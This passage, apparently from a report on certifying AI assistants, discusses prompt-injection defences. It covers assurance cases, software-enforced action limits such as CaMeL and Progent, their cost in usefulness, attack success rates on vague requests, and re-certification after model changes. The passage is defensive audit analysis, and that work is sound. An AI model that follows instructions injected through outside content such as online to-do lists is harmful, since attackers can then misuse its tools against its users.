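| Attackers deceive the model in at most a stated share of cases | Adaptive tests with a stated number of attempts | A better attack or a new model |
| A deceived model cannot send email | Code inspection and tests with a hostile replacement | A new tool, changed permissions or a software error |
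| A wrong calendar entry causes little harm | Analysis of the intended use | A new use, such as hospital appointments |

The limit on what the assistant can do has to be strict enough to prevent serious harm. An assistant that can only make payments would still be dangerous. A better limit would cap the amount and allow only recipients the user has already approved.

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) also assume that some attacks will succeed. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence and possible objections. Theirs covers safeguards from access controls at the input to checks on how people use the output, and developers revise it when they discover a new attack. An assurance case like this would suit a certificate that damage from attacks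 is limited, because the auditor could see which claim a new attack affects. The researchers illustrate the method with examples but do not test whether it prevents incidents.

### The cost in usefulness

Strict limits may make an assistant much less useful. On AgentDojo, the adapted CaMeL completed half as many tasks as Progent. The computer-use version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although it improved some smaller open models by up to 19%.

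Limits interfere most with vague requests, which are also the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to outside content. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content determine the action, for example by asking the assistant to do everything on an online to-do list. It succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for the two more specific kinds of request. A user who makes the first kind of request wants the assistant to follow whatever instructions it finds, which is the behaviour the attacker exploits. CaMeL can't plan the tasks on an online to-do list in advance because its planning model isn't allowed to read the list.

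The objection is weaker for a narrow product, because its developer can predict which actions it will need. The choir assistant loses nothing useful if it can't make payments. Strict limits would restrict a general office assistant much more, so its supplier might reasonably choose looser ones with human confirmation. The loss of performance may also shrink as models improve, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protected system lost less with more capable models.

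Poorly fitted limits can make an assistant less useful without making it much more secure. *INFUSE* tested assistants that run commands directly on a computer. Progent reduced task completion by 64% to 75% in relative terms on three of the four models, while a simplified control based on CaMeL's principle barely changed the attack success rate. Both defences were adaptations, so the results don't apply to the original systems, but they show that an auditor has to test the installed version of a defence and can't rely on published results for a defence with the same name.

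### When the supplier changes the model

The maker of an assistant often rents its language model from another company, which may update or withdraw it. A deception rate measured on the old model is weak evidence of the new model's rate. Mock and colleagues therefore want developers to plan tests for changes to the underlying model as well as to the application. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues likewise treat further training as a substantial change that requires new evidence about the safeguards.

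A certificate issued once, before release, is poorly suited to language-model assistants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries at deployment and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards. Assistants that plan their own actions and use outside tools fit neither assumption well. Many of them may also not count as high-risk, in which case Article 15 would not apply to them.

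A limit enforced by ordinary software can remain valid when the model changes, because the software refuses the same actions whichever model requests them. The auditor would still need to repeat the deception tests and check that the assistant remains useful, but would not have to reassess the permissions. However, if the supplier of the choir assistant gives it access to a bank account, the certified limit no longer describes the product, even if the language model is unchanged.
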